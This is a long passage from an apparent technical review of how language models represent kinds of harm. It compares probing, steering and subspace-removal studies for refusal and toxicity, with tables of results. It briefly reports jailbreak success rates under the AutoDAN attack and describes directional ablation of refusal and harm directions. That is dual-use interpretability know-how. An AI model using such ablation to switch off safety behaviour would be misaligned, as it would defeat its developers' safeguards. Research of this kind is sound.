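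Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, provide a partial check, although their directions concern refusal. They computed 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B, ten of them against a common pool of harmless prompts. The eleventh came from XSTest, a test set with its own harmless prompts that sound unsafe. Six of the ten concern safety or content policy, as XSTest does. The cosines among these six average 0.77, and their cosines with the XSTest direction average 0.55. The common pool, the content of XSTest or both may explain the difference. Still, an average of 0.55 without a common pool suggests that the pool does not account for all of the overlap.

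One remedy is to contrast each harm with the other harms. The direction for threats becomes the mean for threats minus the mean for all the other categories, so the harmless baseline no longer appears. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a similar method, subtracting the mean of the whole dataset, as a common fallback when matched examples are missing. If the categories are equally large, the two methods give vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length.

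Centring lowers the baseline cosine between directions, because centred directions add up to zero and so point away from each other on average. With K categories and equal, independent displacements, the expected cosine is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.33 for 4 categories and −0.10 for 11. With four categories, a cosine of zero between two centred directions is therefore a sign of similarity.

Contrasting harms with each other also removes any real component that all of them share. This method can find what distinguishes threats from insults, but it cannot show whether the model has a general concept of harm. Testing for a general concept requires separate harmless examples for each category, like the matched prompts of Park and colleagues. With independent baselines, the cosines between category directions would be near zero by default, so a clearly positive value would suggest a shared component.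 That component might still be a style common to all the harmful prompts.

Labels that occur together can also create overlap. Suppose the model represents insult and obscenity along perpendicular directions of equal strength. In an invented collection, a fifth of the comments are insulting and a fifth are obscene. Obscenity appears in 60% of the insults but only 10% of the other comments, a difference of 0.5. Subtracting the mean of the other comments from the mean of the insults gives (1, 0.5) for insult, and the same calculation gives (0.5, 1) for obscenity. These have a cosine of 0.8, although the underlying directions are perpendicular.

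*ConceptBasis* (Zhou and Gerych, 2026) addresses this by estimating all the directions in one regression, so that each captures the effect of its own label with the others held constant. In the invented collection, this would recover the perpendicular directions. In the paper's experiments on a model of images and text, the regression reduced the typical overlap between 256 concepts from 0.171 to 0.111. Training small added networks lowered it further to 0.057, but made the directions somewhat worse at detecting their own concepts. They scored 0.868, against 0.907 for ordinary differences of means, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can use overlap with related concepts as evidence, even though that overlap is unwanted in steering.

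### From readings to behaviour

A correctly measured cosine still predicts only the readings at the layer where the steering is applied. Later layers are nonlinear, so they do not pass the change on in proportion. For example, most language models rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. Adding a perpendicular vector 0.6 times as long as the activation makes the activation 17% longer. Rescaling then shrinks every reading perpendicular to the added vector by 14%, although the cosine predicts no change in those readings. Other parts of a layer respond only when a combination of readings passes some level, so a slightly larger push may have a large effect where a smaller one had none.

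When Park and colleagues added the category-specific parts, the general harm signal rose in later layers. Rescaling alone cannot explain this rise, because random perpendicular directions of the same length had less effect. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter test of independence, in which removing one direction must not change the activations' alignment with the other across layers.

Even a lasting change in a reading may not show up in the text. Gangloff asked a language model to judge which of two texts was more about a mathematical concept. Inserting one relevant sentence into an unrelated text raised the reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge often detected the difference. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge found no difference in at least 95% of comparisons. Emotion directions were much better than mathematical ones at making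 the model more likely to write the concept's name, so the gap between readings and text probably varies among harms too. It may be smaller for profanity, which depends on particular words, than for polite threats.

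## Probing studies: do harms lie along one direction?

The cosines in the previous section came from four categories of harm in a small model from 2019. Two later studies covered more harms in larger models, but their results differ. Shah and colleagues found that 55 harm directions in Llama 3.1 8B almost coincide. In a 2026 research report on OLMo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that seven harm directions stay distinct throughout training.

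### Fifty-five probes with almost the same direction

Shah and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 55 subcategories in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions with 11 categories and five subcategories in each. The dataset for each probe contained only ten harmful prompts, plus ten everyday instructions from Alpaca, a general dataset for training models to follow requests. All the probes used the same ten instructions. The probes read the output of the model's attention blocks, the parts that pass information between tokens. They averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data, but each test set was a tenth of the data, equivalent to one harmful prompt and one harmless one.

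The next step was to find out how many dimensions the 55 directions fill. Singular value decomposition finds the direction that captures as much as possible of the vectors' total squared length, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. If the k-th of these captures a squared length of σ_k², the *effective rank* is the smallest K for which

(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_n²) ≥ τ

In every layer except the second-to-last, a single direction captured at least 95% of the total squared length, so the effective rank was 1 at the threshold τ = 0.95.

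If the vectors are equally long, their cosines must be very high. Suppose all 55 have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c. Then σ₁² = 1 + 54c and the total is 55, so

(1 + 54c) / 55 ≥ 0.95, which gives c ≥ 0.949

The root mean square of the cosines is at least 0.949, even if they are not all equal. By the calculation in the previous section, lowering one reading while holding another fixed would then take a vector about three times as long as usual, which would make controlling each harm separately almost impossible.

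Unequal vector lengths would weaken this conclusion, because longer vectors count for more in the effective rank. Two perpendicular vectors with lengths 10 and 1 also have an effective rank of 1, since the longer one accounts for 99% of the total squared length. Shah and colleagues trained all their probes with the same settings, so the lengths are probably similar, but the effective rank can't confirm that.

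More seriously, the common direction may have little to do with harm. CatQA's subcategories include human trafficking and ransomware, but also retirement planning and tax planning, under the heading of tailored financial advice. A direction that is nearly the same for all of these may reflect the ten shared instructions or a difference in style between CatQA and Alpaca.

The highest-scoring words also suggest that the probes don't distinguish between kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues ranked words from 300 passages in RealToxicityPrompts by their probe scores. The weapons probe in layer 16 and the data-theft probe in layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The researchers also grouped the 55 directions by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 categories. The average adjusted Rand index was 0.0003, where 1 is a perfect match and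 0 is the level expected by chance. If the small differences between directions reflected kinds of harm, similar harms such as ransomware and spyware should have been grouped together.

The probes were also much less accurate on other datasets. On a mix of school maths problems and harmful requests from the HarmBench test collection, the combined classifier's average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier did better on the middle layers than on the first and last ones, where it tended to classify harmful requests as safe.

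One of their tests counts against a single direction. When they removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probes still averaged 87%. The new probes' directions also nearly coincided, though less closely than the original ones. Their effective rank was 1 in all layers only once τ was lowered to 0.84. At least two perpendicular directions therefore separate these harmful prompts from these harmless ones, and each is largely shared by all the subcategories.

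### Steering along the common direction

Shah and colleagues then tested the top singular direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies out of 100 | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 55% |
| Removing all 55 directions | 91 | 51% |
| Removing the top direction | 91 | 60% |

Two extra safe replies out of 100 could easily be chance. Subtracting a multiple of the top direction worked better than removing it. At the best setting, every reply was safe and the MMLU score fell slightly. But the unmodified model had given only 11 unsafe replies, so there was little harm to reduce. A harder test used AutoDAN, an automated attack that improves its jailbreak prompts over many rounds, on 200 requests. Steering cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama, but in Qwen 2 7B the rate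 was 100% with and without steering.

These results show that a common direction can change behaviour in one model, but not that it works better than category directions, because the experiment did not include steering along those. MMLU is also a poor measure of over-refusal, since its exam questions rarely resemble harmful requests.

### Seven categories through training

Maruyama and Pace used 1,000 training prompts for each of the seven most common categories in BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful prompts sorted by type. This was a hundred times as many prompts per category as in the CatQA study. The harmless prompts again came from Alpaca. They computed each direction as a difference of means at layer 15, and repeated the calculation at 39 checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training, starting with the random weights before training began.

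Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse formed a fairly tight cluster. Privacy violation was furthest from the rest, with hate speech and discrimination in between. The researchers found a similar order when they compared each category with a pooled direction. This is partly because the pool gave all seven categories equal weight, so the four similar ones made up more than half of it.

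Each category's similarity to the pooled direction changed sharply in roughly the first thousand steps of pretraining, then stayed fairly stable for the remaining 900,000 or so. The cosine similarities between pairs of categories changed most before step 100,000. Fine-tuning on example conversations later moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to the pooled direction, but the categories did not merge.

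All seven harm directions rotated at the same points in training, especially at the transitions between phases, and the average activation for harmless prompts shifted at the same times. Much of the change in the directions therefore had little to do with harm in particular. Training seems to have reorganised the whole activation space, and the harm directions moved with it.

Steering gave some evidence that directions from later in training affect behaviour. Maruyama and Pace applied directions from six checkpoints to the finished model, which normally refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the start of training produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Adding a harm direction from about step 100,000 or later raised refusals, sometimes to nearly 100%, while subtracting it lowered them only modestly.

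This seems to conflict with the Llama result, in which subtracting the direction made replies safer. The sign of the direction may partly explain the difference. Singular value decomposition does not determine which way its directions point, so subtracting the top one could have pushed the activations towards harm and triggered refusals.

### What remains after removing the shared part

Park and colleagues also used CatQA's 11 main categories, with 100 of their matched pairs in each. They added each category's remainder (r_c in the opening section) to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm.

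The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects in all three models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, while the remainder for illegal activity raised it by 5.1 points. The ranking of categories is unlikely to be noise, because it was nearly the same across models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

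Some harms therefore seem to have a part of their own that affects the model's judgement of harm, even with well-matched prompts. The experiment doesn't show how large that part naturally is, because Park and colleagues rescaled every remainder to the same length within each model before adding it. A remainder that makes up a twentieth of its category direction would have been added at the same strength as one that makes up half.

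### Self-harm in four models

We can first ask whether one harm has a single direction, before asking whether several harms share one. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) examined this in four small models, using social media posts about self-harm and ordinary posts. They compared two measures at each model's best layer.

The first measure was the AUROC of a trained probe. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second was Cohen's d for the difference-of-means direction, which is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by their typical spread. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, we can convert d into the AUROC that the direction would have on its own. The last column shows this converted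 AUROC for the larger of the two datasets, which has 600 posts.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Cohen's d | AUROC implied by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.92 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.95 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

In the first three models, the difference of means does nearly as well as the probe. In Gemma, it does much worse. The pattern was the same on the other dataset. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that Gemma's self-harm signal is spread across the activation space rather than concentrated in one direction.

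Gemma's result may instead mean that a good single direction exists but the difference of means is a poor choice. A linear probe also scores every post along a single direction. In the two-coordinate example from the opening section, raising the standard deviation of the noisier coordinate to 10 would leave the difference of means with a d of only 0.2, while a probe that nearly ignores that coordinate would have a d of 1.0. In either case, Gemma would be difficult to steer with differences of means.

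The direction for a given harm also changes with depth. In all four models, self-harm directions in neighbouring layers had average cosines between 0.76 and 0.92, but the cosines between the first and last thirds of the network averaged only 0.14 to 0.38. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge and behaviour from models, reports a similar pattern for toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B, where most pairs of layers had cosines below 0.5. The paper therefore uses a separate direction for each layer. A claim that harms share one direction can therefore apply to only one layer at a time.

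### What else the probes detect

Harmful and harmless test prompts usually differ in more than harm. Many studies contrast Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, with AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop, while almost no Alpaca prompt ends in punctuation. A rule based only on the last character separates the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99.

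The OLMo checkpoints show the same problem. Maruyama and Pace found very high AUROCs even for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about harm. A random network still turns the same words into similar activations, so a direction can separate prompts by vocabulary. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. It stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy, so some other clue must have survived the rewriting.

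The arrangement of the seven categories was also partly visible before training, so violence and crime may cluster together partly because of shared vocabulary. Privacy might stand apart for a similarly superficial reason, such as its prompts tending to use a different kind of question.

For a stricter test, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes had over 98% accuracy on the original data but classified only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased these prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes had evidently relied on the form of the requests. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original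 data.

Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harm, because the models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly when asked directly. But that test used the original prompts, which are easy to separate by wording, so we can't infer from it how the models would have handled the bread question.

Maruyama and Pace got a more encouraging result with the same altered prompts. The AUROC was near chance in the untrained model and rose over training, as it should if the model gradually learns about harm. The two findings are compatible because AUROC measures only ranking. The bomb question can score higher than the bread question even if both score above the threshold for blocking.

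*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured ranking and blocking on the same prompts. Each of its 450 pairs matched a harmful request with a similarly phrased harmless one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it for an authorised investigation. The test used directions from AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, with thresholds chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests. The results below are for the main set of 70 pairs.

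| Measure | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary test prompts | 0.996 to 0.999 |
| AUROC on matched pairs | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Harmful request scores above its own partner | 83% to 93% |
| Harmful requests caught | 94% to 100% |
| Matched harmless requests blocked | 69% to 99% |

A gate with these thresholds would refuse far too many requests from people doing legitimate work on sensitive topics. In Llama, it blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests. The problem was milder on a different dataset, where the probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

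The failure comes at least partly from the training examples. Probes that Schwarz trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested. The activations therefore contain information about what a request asks for, beyond its topic, but a direction estimated from loosely matched prompts mostly misses it.

### Grammar as a confound

Grammar might also explain some of these results. An experiment posted on a web forum used 20 sets of four sentences. Each set had a command and a statement about something harmful, and a command and a statement about something neutral. For example, one set had requests for tutorials on making a bomb and a candle, and a factual sentence about each. The experiment measured how far each of the 80 sentences lay along a chosen direction in nine models.

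*Partial η²* measures the size of a factor's effect. It is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation that no factor explains. It averaged 0.638 for grammatical form and 0.083 for harmful content. Form had a significant effect in all nine models, and content had a significant effect in five of them.

The direction came from pairs of phrases for refusing and agreeing, such as "I can't" and "Of course", so the result is about the language of refusal. A direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests might behave differently. A second test tried to address this with a direction based on the differences between harmful and neutral commands, and form still dominated, at 0.613 against 0.006. But that direction was the first principal component of the differences. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average difference first, which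 here would remove what all the harmful commands have in common. The experiment is a good reason to control for grammar, but weak evidence that models have no direction for harm.

Shortcuts can make the directions for different categories look more or less similar than they are. If all the harmful prompts are questions and all the harmless ones are commands, every category's direction will include that difference, and the cosines between them will be too high. If threats mostly appear as statements and fraud as questions, the cosine between those two categories' directions will be too low.

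### Why the studies disagree

The choice of threshold, τ, accounts for some of the disagreement. Suppose seven directions of equal length all have cosines of 0.7 with one another. One component captures 74% of their total squared length. Their effective rank, the number of components needed to capture a share τ of that total, is 1 when τ is 0.70 and 6 when τ is 0.95. A researcher could fairly describe them as almost one direction or as a structured set.

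Estimates from ten prompts are noisy, but independent noise pushes cosines towards zero, so it can't explain cosines near 0.95. However, the CatQA probes all used the same ten harmless prompts, which raises their cosines for the reasons given in the previous section. The OLMo study also shared its Alpaca prompts across categories, so its cosines are probably somewhat too high.

The studies also used activations from different parts of the model. Shah and colleagues used attention outputs at every token, while Maruyama and Pace used the main stream of activations that runs through all the layers. Such choices can greatly change the resulting direction. In four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens and another from the last token alone. The two directions were 73 degrees apart (cosine 0.29), yet each still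 separated harmful from harmless prompts well on the other's activations, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Two research groups could therefore each report a single harm direction in the same layer but be describing quite different vectors.

Probes and differences of means can also give directions that differ just as much. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied whether a model follows its developer's instructions or the user's when they conflict. On the same data, the two methods gave directions with an average absolute cosine of 0.069. In Llorente-Saguer's experiments, by contrast, a trained direction for harm lay only about 9 degrees from the difference of means, possibly because the training started there.

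The choice of which direction to remove also helps explain why two removal tests appear to disagree. Llorente-Saguer removed one direction and refitted, as Shah and colleagues had, but found that the average AUROC fell to 0.60 with the largest-value method and 0.78 with the last token. The CatQA study had removed the probes' weight vectors, which can leave much of the difference between the groups in place. In the two-dimensional example from the opening section, the difference of means was (1, 1) and the probe's weights were (0.25, 1). Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of about (0.71, −0.18), half as long as the original, which a new probe can still use to separate the groups. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference of means itself, which makes the two averages identical in the training data and leaves little that a linear classifier can use. The sharp fall is therefore partly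 a result of the test's design, and neither result establishes how many directions the model uses.

Finally, a finding about one model's geometry may not hold for other models, or even for a fine-tuned version of the same model. Llorente-Saguer found that the harm direction rotated by 17 to 39 degrees between the base and chat versions of three model families, but by 73 degrees in Gemma 3. In the Gemma 3 chat model, the base model's direction detected 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, while a newly estimated direction detected 75%.

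### What a decisive study would hold fixed

A better study would pair every harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same topic, length and grammar, using a separate set of harmless prompts for each category. It would keep the form of the requests constant across categories, so that threats and fraud did not differ in grammar. For each category, it would find one direction with a probe and another by taking a difference of means, all at the same layer and token position. Several hundred pairs per category would probably be enough, provided that no prompt supplied tokens to both the training and the test data.

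The study would also need to measure its own noise. One way is to split the pairs for each category in half and estimate the direction twice. If the noise is independent, then

corrected cosine = cos(v_i, v_j) / √(s_i s_j)

v_i and v_j are directions estimated from half the data, and s_i is the cosine between the directions from the two halves of category i. Suppose the cosine between threats and slurs is 0.6. If s_i is 0.7 for both categories, the corrected cosine is 0.86, and the two harms are nearly aligned. If s_i is 0.95 for both, the corrected cosine is 0.63, and much of the difference between the harms is real.

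Two controls would show whether the cosines reflect harm. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the pattern comes from vocabulary. Repeating it with pairs that differ in some harmless way, such as recipes with and without meat, would show how high the cosines are for any consistent contrast.

Cosines would still be an indirect measure, so the study should also test each direction on the other categories' pairs. If a direction trained on threats ranks slurs above their harmless partners almost as well as a direction trained on slurs, one detector could cover both. If it ranks them no better than chance, threats and slurs need separate detectors. An intermediate result would favour a shared component with a correction for each category, and the difference in accuracy between the two directions would show how much the correction could help.

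## Steering against toxic text: one vector, several or a subspace

Only steering experiments show how the number of directions affects the text, though probes and cosines can suggest how many a steering method needs. Cho and colleagues made the most direct comparison for toxic text, steering GPT-2 Large with a single toxicity vector and then with several category vectors. Their method, DAPI, also includes a gate and a variable strength, so the two versions differ in more than the number of vectors.

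### How DAPI works

DAPI starts with probes trained on Jigsaw comments. Cho and colleagues averaged the last layer's activations over each comment and trained a classifier to distinguish insults, identity attacks, obscenity, threats and "other" (toxic comments without a specific label). Each class's weights in the classifier form one vector. The single vector comes from a probe trained only to separate toxic comments from the rest.

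The overlap penalty mentioned earlier is part of the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ Σ |cos(w_i, w_j)|

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors, and λ was 0.01. The penalty lowered the average cosine from about 0.36 to 0.25 and changed the words closest to each vector. Without the penalty, the insult, obscenity and "other" vectors all lay closest to nearly the same swear words. The threat vector's closest words were "kill", "stabbing" and "murdering" when the penalty was applied. The identity vector's closest words were mostly names of groups, such as "gays" and "lesbians", with or without the penalty.

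Each time the model generates a token, DAPI averages the activations for all the tokens so far and picks the category vector with the highest cosine to that average. If even the highest cosine is negative, it skips steering for that token. Otherwise it subtracts α times the chosen vector w from the last layer's output. The model then scores every token t in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of this output with e_t, a stored vector for that token. Steering therefore changes each score by

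change in score of t = −α(w·e_t)

DAPI thus works much like a list of word penalties that changes with the context. This suits profanity and slurs better than polite threats, which use ordinary words. Subtracting the identity vector therefore also makes the model less likely to mention gay people, even in harmless sentences. Cho and colleagues did not test for this side effect.

The last step sets the strength α. DAPI compares the model's predictions without steering and with a trial strength of 12.5, using only the most likely tokens from each. It derives α from the KL divergence between them, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The average α was 16.8, almost the same as the fixed strength of 17 in the simpler version, so any benefit comes from distributing the steering differently between tokens.

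### Results by category

The test used 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts chosen as especially likely to produce toxic text. GPT-2 Large continued each prompt with up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scored the continuation for toxicity. For the category results, Cho and colleagues grouped the prompts by their highest Perspective category score and left out the variable strength.

| Prompt group | Unsteered | Single vector | Several vectors | Further reduction from several |
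|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 | 10% |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 | 56% |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 | 53% |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 | 47% |

Cho and colleagues attribute the pattern to class imbalance. They say the single vector mostly captured the common categories, obscenity and insult, and so failed on the rare ones. The results for obscenity and identity attack fit this explanation, but those for insult don't. Insults are nearly as common as obscenity in the Jigsaw data, yet using several vectors almost halved the toxicity that remained with a single vector.

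The threat results are also hard to explain by imbalance alone. The single vector reduced toxicity by 41% on threat prompts and 32% on identity prompts, although the training data had about three times as many identity attacks as threats. Based on the earlier calculation for a pooled direction with the Jigsaw mix, the reduction should have been larger on identity prompts.

Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers sorted the prompts. They put profane prompts in the insult group, and flirtatious and sexually explicit ones in the obscene group. The obscene group may therefore have had little in common with the comments used to train the obscenity vector, which would explain why that group gained so little.

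The best test of the imbalance explanation would be a single vector trained on equal numbers of each category. Cho and colleagues did not train one, but another of their experiments comes close. They added up all five vectors instead of choosing the best match, and weighted them by a softmax of the cosines, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the cosine. Cosines are small numbers, so unless they rescaled them first, the weights would be almost equal. For example, with one cosine of 0.20 and four of 0.05, the best match would get 22.5% of the weight and each of the others 19.4%.

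This nearly equal mixture gave an overall toxicity of 0.106, compared with 0.089 for choosing one of the vectors and 0.224 for the single vector. DAPI therefore seems to keep most of its advantage without any real choice between categories. Balance may explain some of the mixture's advantage over the single vector, but the mixture also had the gate and, presumably, the variable strength, which the single vector lacked.

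### The catch-all vector

Cho and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributes.

| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.4153 | 18.7715 |
| Single vector | 0.2241 | 20.1101 |
| Full DAPI | 0.0892 | 18.7813 |
| Without variable strength | 0.1398 | 18.7826 |
| Without the overlap penalty | 0.1403 | 18.7826 |
| Without the "other" vector | 0.2742 | 18.7715 |

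The last three rows are probably cumulative, so each version also lacks the parts removed in the rows above it. Cho and colleagues describe the rows as sequential and say the penalty made no significant difference, which would be odd if removing it alone had raised toxicity from 0.089 to 0.140. If so, the penalty lowered the cosines but had almost no effect on the text.

The "other" vector mattered far more. Without it, toxicity nearly doubled, and the four named categories together did worse than the single vector. A closed list of categories is especially risky with a gate, because the gate turns steering off completely when a toxic continuation matches none of them, whereas a single vector that always applies may still have some effect. Any closed list therefore needs a fallback, which will probably be needed often, since 37% of toxic Jigsaw comments have no specific label.

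DAPI's fallback vector, "other", seems to match text more readily than the four named vectors. Cho and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Without the "other" vector, perplexity is identical to the unsteered model's to four decimal places, so the named vectors apparently never matched this text. Adding the "other" vector raises perplexity slightly. This vector may also account for much of the steering on toxic prompts, but the paper doesn't give the share of tokens for which DAPI chose each vector.

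Even so, the "other" vector is a poor substitute for a component shared by all harms. After the penalty, its cosine similarity was 0.44 with the insult vector and 0.43 with the obscenity vector, but only 0.01 with the threat vector. It would probably do little against an unusual threat that the threat vector missed.

The gate also helped. When Cho and colleagues applied the best-matching vector even at negative cosines, toxicity rose from 0.089 to 0.145 and perplexity from 18.8 to 21.9. But low perplexity on Wikipedia text mostly shows that the gate stays off there. Human ratings are better evidence of the quality of steered text. Four language-processing experts compared continuations for 100 prompts and rated DAPI's as less toxic than the unsteered model's and equally natural.

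### How far the DAPI results extend

DAPI also worked on GPT-2 XL, which is about twice as large. It reduced toxicity by 79%, from 0.483 to 0.103, while a single vector reduced it to 0.335. The benefit was smaller on FairPrism, a different collection of prompts, where DAPI reduced toxicity by 37%, from 0.230 to 0.146, and the single vector reduced it to 0.183. Both models date from 2019, and neither had the safety training that current chat models receive. The 20-token continuations are also too short to contain a developed threat or a set of instructions.

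More importantly for the choice between designs, the category table gives only overall toxicity scores. The score for threat prompts could have fallen because the model swore less while still making threats. The results also don't show whether there was leakage, for example whether subtracting the threat vector reduced insults too. Perspective had already scored the prompts by category so that they could be sorted, and scoring the continuations the same way would have filled both gaps.

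### Adapting one direction to each input

A method can also adapt to different kinds of toxicity without naming them. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a separate vector for each input to Llama 3 8B. They averaged the differences between the toxic and non-toxic versions of the labelled examples most similar to the input, then mixed in a quarter of the global vector, which is the average over all examples. They then steered 36 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention blocks.

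| Vector | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| Global | 0.183 | 13.0 |
| From the nearest 64 examples | 0.236 | 15.9 |
| From the nearest 128 examples | 0.222 | 14.8 |
| From the nearest 256 examples | 0.173 | 14.8 |

The most specific vectors did worst, probably because averages of fewer examples are noisier. Only the largest neighbourhood beat the global vector, by 0.010, and it raised perplexity by 1.7. A stronger global vector might have achieved as much. On another dataset, steering 72 heads instead of 36 with the global vector lowered toxicity from 0.364 to 0.323 and raised perplexity by only 0.5.

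These results give reason for caution about category vectors, since rare categories also provide few examples. However, the prompts in the table come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written toxic statements about social groups. They vary less than a mixture of threats, profanity and sexual material would, so specific vectors have less opportunity to help.

How a method sets the steering strength can matter at least as much as how many vectors it uses. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a single non-toxicity direction in Llama 3.3 70B, after a system prompt had told the model to insult and demean people. Adding a fixed multiple of the direction restored civil replies only at strengths that ruined the model's ability to follow instructions. Methods that accounted for where the activation already lay along the direction did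 about as well, with no measurable loss of that ability. The test used only 42 prompts and one style of abuse, so it does not show whether the same direction would work against threats or slurs.

### Removing a toxic subspace

Subspace methods remove several directions at once without assigning each to a kind of harm. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one for the feed-forward blocks, the parts of a model that process each token separately. Each block outputs a weighted sum of thousands of stored vectors, with weights that depend on the input.

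Some stored vectors promote toxic words, but deleting them one by one has little effect. In a follow-up, *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 most toxic vectors. The toxicity score fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model.

For example, suppose a block stores (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and toxicity lies along (1, 0). Deleting (1, 0) doesn't help because (1, 1) − (0, 1) gives the same vector. But setting the first coordinate of every stored vector to zero leaves only multiples of (0, 1), and no combination of those can produce the toxic direction.

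GloSS applies this idea to a whole subspace:

1. It runs the model on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each layer, it finds the main directions in which the feed-forward outputs of each pair differ.
2. It lists the words that each direction promotes most and calculates what share of them appear on a list of bad words.
3. It keeps the directions with unusually high shares, whatever layer they come from, and uses principal component analysis to combine them into a smaller set of perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_r.
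4. It removes these directions from the feed-forward output weights W in the chosen layers:

W' = (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_r v_rᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P picks out the part of a vector that lies in the toxic subspace. The operation is directional ablation of r directions at once, built permanently into the weights. It needs no extra computation when the model runs, but it has no gate, so it also affects harmless text.

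The 2026 paper reports the following results for newer models. Toxicity is the average Detoxify score for the first ten tokens of each continuation on RealToxicityPrompts, and perplexity is again measured on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Dimensions removed | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 12 of 2,560 | 0.471 | 0.262 | 11.85 | 14.03 |
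| Qwen3 8B | 8 of 4,096 | 0.452 | 0.253 | 10.60 | 11.38 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 of 5,120 | 0.469 | 0.214 | 9.67 | 10.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 4,096 | 0.427 | 0.245 | 9.71 | 11.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 of 3,584 | 0.424 | 0.228 | 15.76 | 17.37 |

Toxicity fell by 43% to 54%, while perplexity rose by 5% to 18%. Repetition also got worse in every model, most of all in Gemma. Removing a random subspace of the same size barely changed toxicity and, in Qwen3 8B, raised perplexity more, to 13.83, so the choice of directions matters. The choice of layers also matters. In the 2025 experiments on Mistral 7B, perplexity was 231.7 when the removal started at layer 2 and 9.7 when it started at layer 3.

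Duan and colleagues argue that one toxic subspace serves all layers, but their evidence for this is mixed. They took a toxic direction d from a middle layer, added 100d to the average activation x at early and late layers, and found that the words closest to the result became swear words. They read the words at every layer with the same matrix E, so the outcome is

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

With a large enough multiple, the second term dominates whatever the layer does with d. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the layers share a representation. A better comparison is with ProFS, which finds a separate toxic subspace for each layer. GloSS did clearly better than ProFS in Qwen3 8B (0.253 against 0.317) but almost the same in Gemma 2 9B (0.228 against 0.231).

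The list of bad words is a bigger problem for covering several kinds of harm. A direction can be included in the subspace only if it promotes listed words, so a direction for polite threats would probably be excluded. In the Qwen3 models, the two most toxic directions promote swear words and sexual terms. The subspace has several dimensions, but they do not correspond to threats, slurs and insults. Duan and colleagues note that a toxicity classifier could replace the list, which might extend the subspace to other harms.

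The published words for Llama and Gemma are less reliable because they are identical to those the 2025 paper gives for OPT 6.7B and Mistral 7B. Models with different vocabularies are unlikely to produce the same words in the same order, so this is probably a copying error.

### A subspace from gradients

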